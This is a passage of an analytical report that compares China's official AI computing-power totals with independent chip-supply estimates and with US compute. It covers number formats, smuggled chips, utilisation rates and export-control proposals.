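Provinces and cities advertise their own totals, often without stating the number format. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) gives Jiangsu, one of China's richest provinces, 88.29 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, including 65.51 for AI. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has more than 125 EFLOPS, 96% of it for AI, according to 廉鹏 (2026). By these figures, Hohhot would have more computing power than all of Jiangsu.

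Hohhot could have more AI capacity than Jiangsu, because it hosts data centres for customers in other parts of China. But it may also rank higher only because the two figures use different number formats. If Jiangsu used FP32 and Hohhot FP16, even the smallest likely conversion, a factor of two, would raise Jiangsu's AI capacity to 131 EFLOPS, above Hohhot's 120. A factor of eight would give Jiangsu 524 EFLOPS, a third of the national total, which is hard to believe.

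Hohhot has an incentive to report a large computing capacity. It promotes itself as China's "cloud valley", aims to become a "world computing valley" and spends 128 million yuan a year supporting the industry, including 50 million yuan in vouchers for computing power.

Rack counts can sometimes show whether a local total is plausible. In 2025 the Qingyang cluster in Gansu reported more than 50 EFLOPS of AI capacity and 31,000 standard racks, which can supply 77.5 megawatts. Nvidia's eight-H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts and has a peak of 7.9 PFLOPS in FP16, so 50 EFLOPS would require about 6,300 of these servers and 65 megawatts. A100s would need about 130 megawatts. If the total is in FP16, Qingyang's numbers are therefore consistent only if nearly the whole site runs on chips about as efficient as the H100, which is subject to US export controls. More likely, the cluster measured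 its capacity in a lower-precision format, or the two numbers cover different sets of buildings. Shanxi, with 514,000 racks, reported only 32 EFLOPS.

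## Comparing China's totals with compute in the United States

The US government publishes no national total for computing power comparable to China's. According to *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a South China Morning Post story reprinted by The Star, this is because private companies own most American AI infrastructure and measure it by different standards. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared countries using figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. It described the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they covered only verified systems.

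The TOP500 ranking of supercomputers is a poor basis for this comparison. The Star's article divides MIIT's 1,882 EFLOPS for March 2026 by China's capacity on that list, gets a ratio of more than 6,000, and cites unnamed experts on a possible "dark pool" of compute. But the TOP500 measures FP64 performance, and China stopped submitting machines in 2022, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025). The list also omits a lot of American AI capacity. El Capitan, the government machine ranked first, had 22% of the AI performance of Colossus, a private system that xAI was running in March 2025.

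Any comparison therefore has to set an official Chinese count against private estimates made by other methods.

### Converting China's total to H100-equivalents

Outside researchers usually state AI capacity as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 has a peak of about 1 PFLOPS in FP16, so 1 EFLOPS equals about 1,000 H100s. MIIT's total of 2,185 EFLOPS for June 2026 therefore equals about 2.2 million H100s, and the official total of 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025 equals about 1.6 million.

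Epoch AI converts with 8-bit rates instead of FP16. This makes no difference for most recent chips, because the H100 and its competitors all run about twice as fast in 8-bit formats as in FP16. Older chips such as the V100 have no comparable speed-up, so they count for half as much in Epoch AI's unit as they would in an FP16 conversion. China's official total would be a little smaller in that unit, depending on how many old chips it includes.

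### Estimates from 2026

The United States leads China in AI compute by about seven to one, according to the most recent estimate. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page of research summaries, reported in October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI calculated these shares from customs and production data.

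CAICT's shares for 2023 were 43% and 33%. Some of the difference must be real, since American companies bought very large numbers of AI chips in 2024 and 2025. CAICT's six-year window and its single yearly average for AI servers may explain some of the rest.

Ownership is even more lopsided. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70%. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total. The Chinese share left out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI added to its data on 30 April 2026, according to its *Changelog*.

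Some American companies now individually have or ship about as much compute as China's official national total. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, slightly more than the official total for all of China at the end of that year. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's count. MIIT's total for all of China that June was only slightly higher.

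### Checking China's total against its chip supply

Researchers can also test the official total against the chips China has bought and made. For ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter, tried to count every channel of supply, and arrived at these central estimates in H100-equivalents:

- Nvidia and AMD chips that China imported legally: about 460,000
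- Smuggled chips: 452,000
- Chinese-made chips: 904,000, of which Huawei made about 700,000
- Chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely: 1,026,000

The sum is about 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Without the chips abroad it is 1.8 million.

Smuggled chips are the most uncertain part of the compute inside China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the amount in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that disappeared from legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI discounts the weaker allegations, assumes that about a quarter of all diversion comes to light, and gets a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by their likely sales and gets 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI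 calls this roughly a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of about 1.9 million H100-equivalents.

| Estimate for China, around the end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | Smuggled chips | Compute abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, legal imports and Chinese chips | about 1.2 | No | No |
| Official total (1,590 EFLOPS) | 1.6 | Unknown | No |
| ChinaTalk, chips in China | 1.8 | Yes | No |
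| Epoch AI, with smuggled chips | about 1.9 | Yes | No |
| ChinaTalk, all compute China can use | 2.8 | Yes | Yes |

The official total is well within the range of these estimates, so there is little sign that the ministries grossly inflate it, but the agreement is too rough to show more than that. The official count could be too low because owners of smuggled chips may not report them and new chips can spend months in transit or storage. But it may also include old accelerators and chips from small Chinese makers. Epoch AI's ownership estimate covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and the smaller makers add about 200,000 H100-equivalents by Zakaria's figures.

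China also has enough data-centre power for the capacity it reports. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei site in Hohhot with about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts for its computing equipment. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 2.2 million H100-equivalents would need about 4.6 gigawatts. The standard racks that China reported at the end of 2025 could supply 34 gigawatts.

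### The 2025 study of AI supercomputers

Before these chip-based estimates, the main source for comparisons was the 2025 study by Pilz and colleagues, whose data Epoch AI maintains. They searched company announcements, existing lists and news reports for individual AI supercomputers. They included a system if it was on a single campus and, when it began operating, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system. They withheld their search method for China because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had disappeared or turned into malware sites.

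For March 2025 they counted 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 110,000 in China, a ratio of nearly eight to one. They also give totals of 910 EFLOPS for the United States and 190 for China, a ratio of less than five to one. These figures are inconsistent, since the American ones work out to 1.07 PFLOPS per H100-equivalent, close to the performance of a real H100, but the Chinese ones work out to 1.73.

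Number formats probably explain this mismatch. The EFLOPS figures appear to be 16-bit. For the H100-equivalents, the researchers divided each system's rate in the lowest precision its chips support by the H100's 8-bit rate. A system with only a 16-bit rate on record therefore counts for half as much as it would in a 16-bit comparison. For many Chinese systems, the dataset has a reported performance figure but no chip type from which to look up an 8-bit rate. If about 85% of the Chinese capacity had only a 16-bit rate, the mismatch would disappear.

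Because of the difference in formats, the researchers' data only weakly support MIIT's total. The researchers estimate that they found 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Multiplying China's 110,000 by 5 to 10 gives 0.55 to 1.1 million, a range that includes MIIT's figure for the same month (748 EFLOPS, or about 0.75 million). But multiplying the 190 EFLOPS by 5 to 10 gives 950 to 1,900 EFLOPS, well above MIIT's figure. The comparison is also partly circular, because the researchers estimated their coverage of China by comparing their count with IDC's national totals, and IDC's total for 2024 was already close to MIIT's.

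Applying the same correction to both countries assumes that the dataset covers both equally well, which is doubtful. It includes 43% of Meta's H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs. It also includes 3% of the recent Nvidia chips at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and none of those at Tencent. If the researchers found 10% of American capacity and 20% of Chinese capacity, the true ratio of American to Chinese 16-bit capacity would be nearly ten to one. If the percentages were reversed, it would be about 2.4 to one.

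The dataset is more useful for the trend. China's share rose to about 40% at the start of 2022, close to CAICT's 45% for the end of 2021, and fell to about 15% by March 2025. The researchers were unsure whether the peak was real or came from limited data, but CAICT's similar estimate from server sales makes a real peak more believable.

### Weak chips and peak rates

MIIT's total combines old and new chips, both fast and slow. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* criticizes such aggregate counts, though it doesn't discuss MIIT's figure. It compares two hypothetical countries with 2 million H100-equivalents each. One has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the most powerful, while the other has 7 million, nearly all of them weaker. It argues that only the first could train the next generation of leading AI models, because weak chips have slower memory and must exchange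 more data over the network.

The article responds to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had argued on a podcast that AI is a parallel computing problem, so China can use four or ten times as many chips. Nvidia has an interest in selling to China, but Huang's argument is partly right. Many weak chips can serve users well, since each request needs only a few of them. Training is harder, because thousands of chips must keep exchanging results.

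The point about memory is weaker than it looks, because for the same total in H100-equivalents, Huawei's Ascend 910C chips would have more memory bandwidth than Nvidia's B200s. A 910C reads from memory at 3.2 terabytes per second and a B200 at 8, but by ChinaTalk's own conversions a 910C is worth about 0.77 H100-equivalents and a B200 about 2.5. That works out to about 4.2 terabytes per second per H100-equivalent for the 910C and 3.2 for the B200. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for the Chinese market, is an even clearer case, because a count of peak operations understates what it can do when running models. According to Pilz and colleagues, it has a seventh of the H100's raw computing power but matches it on some AI models. By Zakaria's count, China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which add only 224,000 H100-equivalents to its total.

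The network is the more serious handicap. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Nvidia's NVLink connection is more than ten times faster than the standard connection used with the 910C. Huawei has since built its own system, but it has less than half of NVLink's bandwidth and weaker software support. But Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing a poor network costs only 10 to 20% of the supercomputer's price.

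Software can also keep a chip well below its peak performance. Pilz and colleagues cite AMD's MI300X, which has a higher peak than the H100 but was judged less useful for large-scale training by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. This affects American totals too, but China depends more on chips with less mature software. New Nvidia chips can also calculate in 4-bit formats at about twice their 8-bit speed, which neither FP16 nor 8-bit totals capture. The American lead is therefore probably bigger than the ratio of H100-equivalents for training the largest models, though it may be smaller for running models.

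### Capacity spread over many sites

A national total does not measure how much capacity one developer can use at once. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies would have to pool their chips more than any American lab does, which is difficult while they compete with one another.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger site has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 would then have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than half of MIIT's total for all of China in June 2026.

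Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents correspond to about 80 EFLOPS in FP16, two thirds of the AI capacity that Hohhot reports. Hohhot's figure is therefore plausible if it is in FP16, but much less so if it is in FP32.

Developers don't always need one giant site. Pilz and colleagues note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both trained large models across several campuses. Some strong models have also needed relatively little hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in late 2024, an amount that 81,000 H100s could in theory supply in a day and a half. The leading models of 2026 need far more, so having many chips in one place matters most for the few companies trying to build them.

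### Idle machines

MIIT put the overall utilisation rate of China's computing facilities at 71.4% at the end of June 2026. Xinhua reported the rate without a definition, and MIIT does not appear to have published one. The rate could be the share of racks with equipment in them, the share of servers under contract or the share of time that machines are running. It almost certainly isn't the share of peak performance, since Pilz and colleagues assume that even large training runs achieve only about 40% of peak.

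Earlier Chinese figures of around 60% were for rack occupancy, so the 71.4% is evidence of improvement only if MIIT used the same measure. Rack occupancy also doesn't measure how much servers are used, since a full rack can hold idle servers.

An estimate of demand suggests that much of the hardware does little work at any given moment. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a companion to Zakaria's article of the same title, Nick Corvino estimated that China's chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other AI services would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Because chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, Corvino raised this to 431,000, then added 128,000 for training, for a minimum of about 558,000.

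Corvino then estimated China's whole stock by assuming that 20% of it is in use at any moment. This gives 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's estimate, but the match is weak evidence because the result depends heavily on that assumption. Assuming 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million. At MIIT's rate of 71.4%, the same demand would need only about 780,000, half the official total for the end of 2025. Either MIIT's rate includes machines that customers have reserved but are not using, or Corvino missed a great deal of demand, or both. Corvino had little information about surveillance and military uses.

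The national average also hides large differences. CAICT reported in November 2025 that use was uneven at centres built by local governments. Yet in May 2026, Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reported that shortages of compute were holding back Chinese AI companies. Machines can sit idle during a shortage if they have old chips, are in small clusters or don't support the leading developers' software, because a company that needs thousands of connected, modern chips gains little from them.

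### Compute that Chinese companies use abroad

Chinese companies also use data centres outside the mainland, especially in Southeast Asia. Zakaria estimates that this adds about 1 million H100-equivalents, more than any other source of supply. The range is wide, from 600,000 to 1.8 million, because cloud companies don't disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers. If the central estimate is right, the official total for the end of 2025 leaves out nearly 40% of the compute available to Chinese companies.

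Zakaria doubts that they can use it for large-scale training because of the delay in sending data between countries. But as a reader of the article pointed out, the chips exchange data mainly with one another inside the data centre during training, so the distance to China matters little. The reader thought Chinese rules on exporting user data were a bigger obstacle.

Whether chips are counted by location or by ownership can determine if China is above or below a legal limit. In December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chaired the US House of Representatives' committee on China, proposed export rules that would cap China's total AI compute at 10% of America's. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China had about 14% as much as the United States, counting chips by location. In April it had estimated that Chinese companies owned about 7% as much as the five big American ones, leaving out smuggled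 chips. Moolenaar's later bill, the SCALE Act, dropped the cap and tied exports to the performance of the best chips that China can make in quantity.

### An outdated comparison still in use

CAICT's figures for the two countries can circulate long after it has replaced them. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) cites a CAICT white paper for the claim that China has about 39% of the world's intelligent computing capacity and the United States 31%. It uses these shares to argue that China has "notable advantages" in the amount of AI computing it has deployed.

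Those shares are for 2022, but the paper came out in October 2025, nine months after CAICT's next edition put the United States ahead. Qian and Liu write in the present tense and don't give the year of the data, so a reader would think China still led, when it had lost its lead by the end of 2023. Their economic simulation doesn't use the shares, so the error doesn't affect it.
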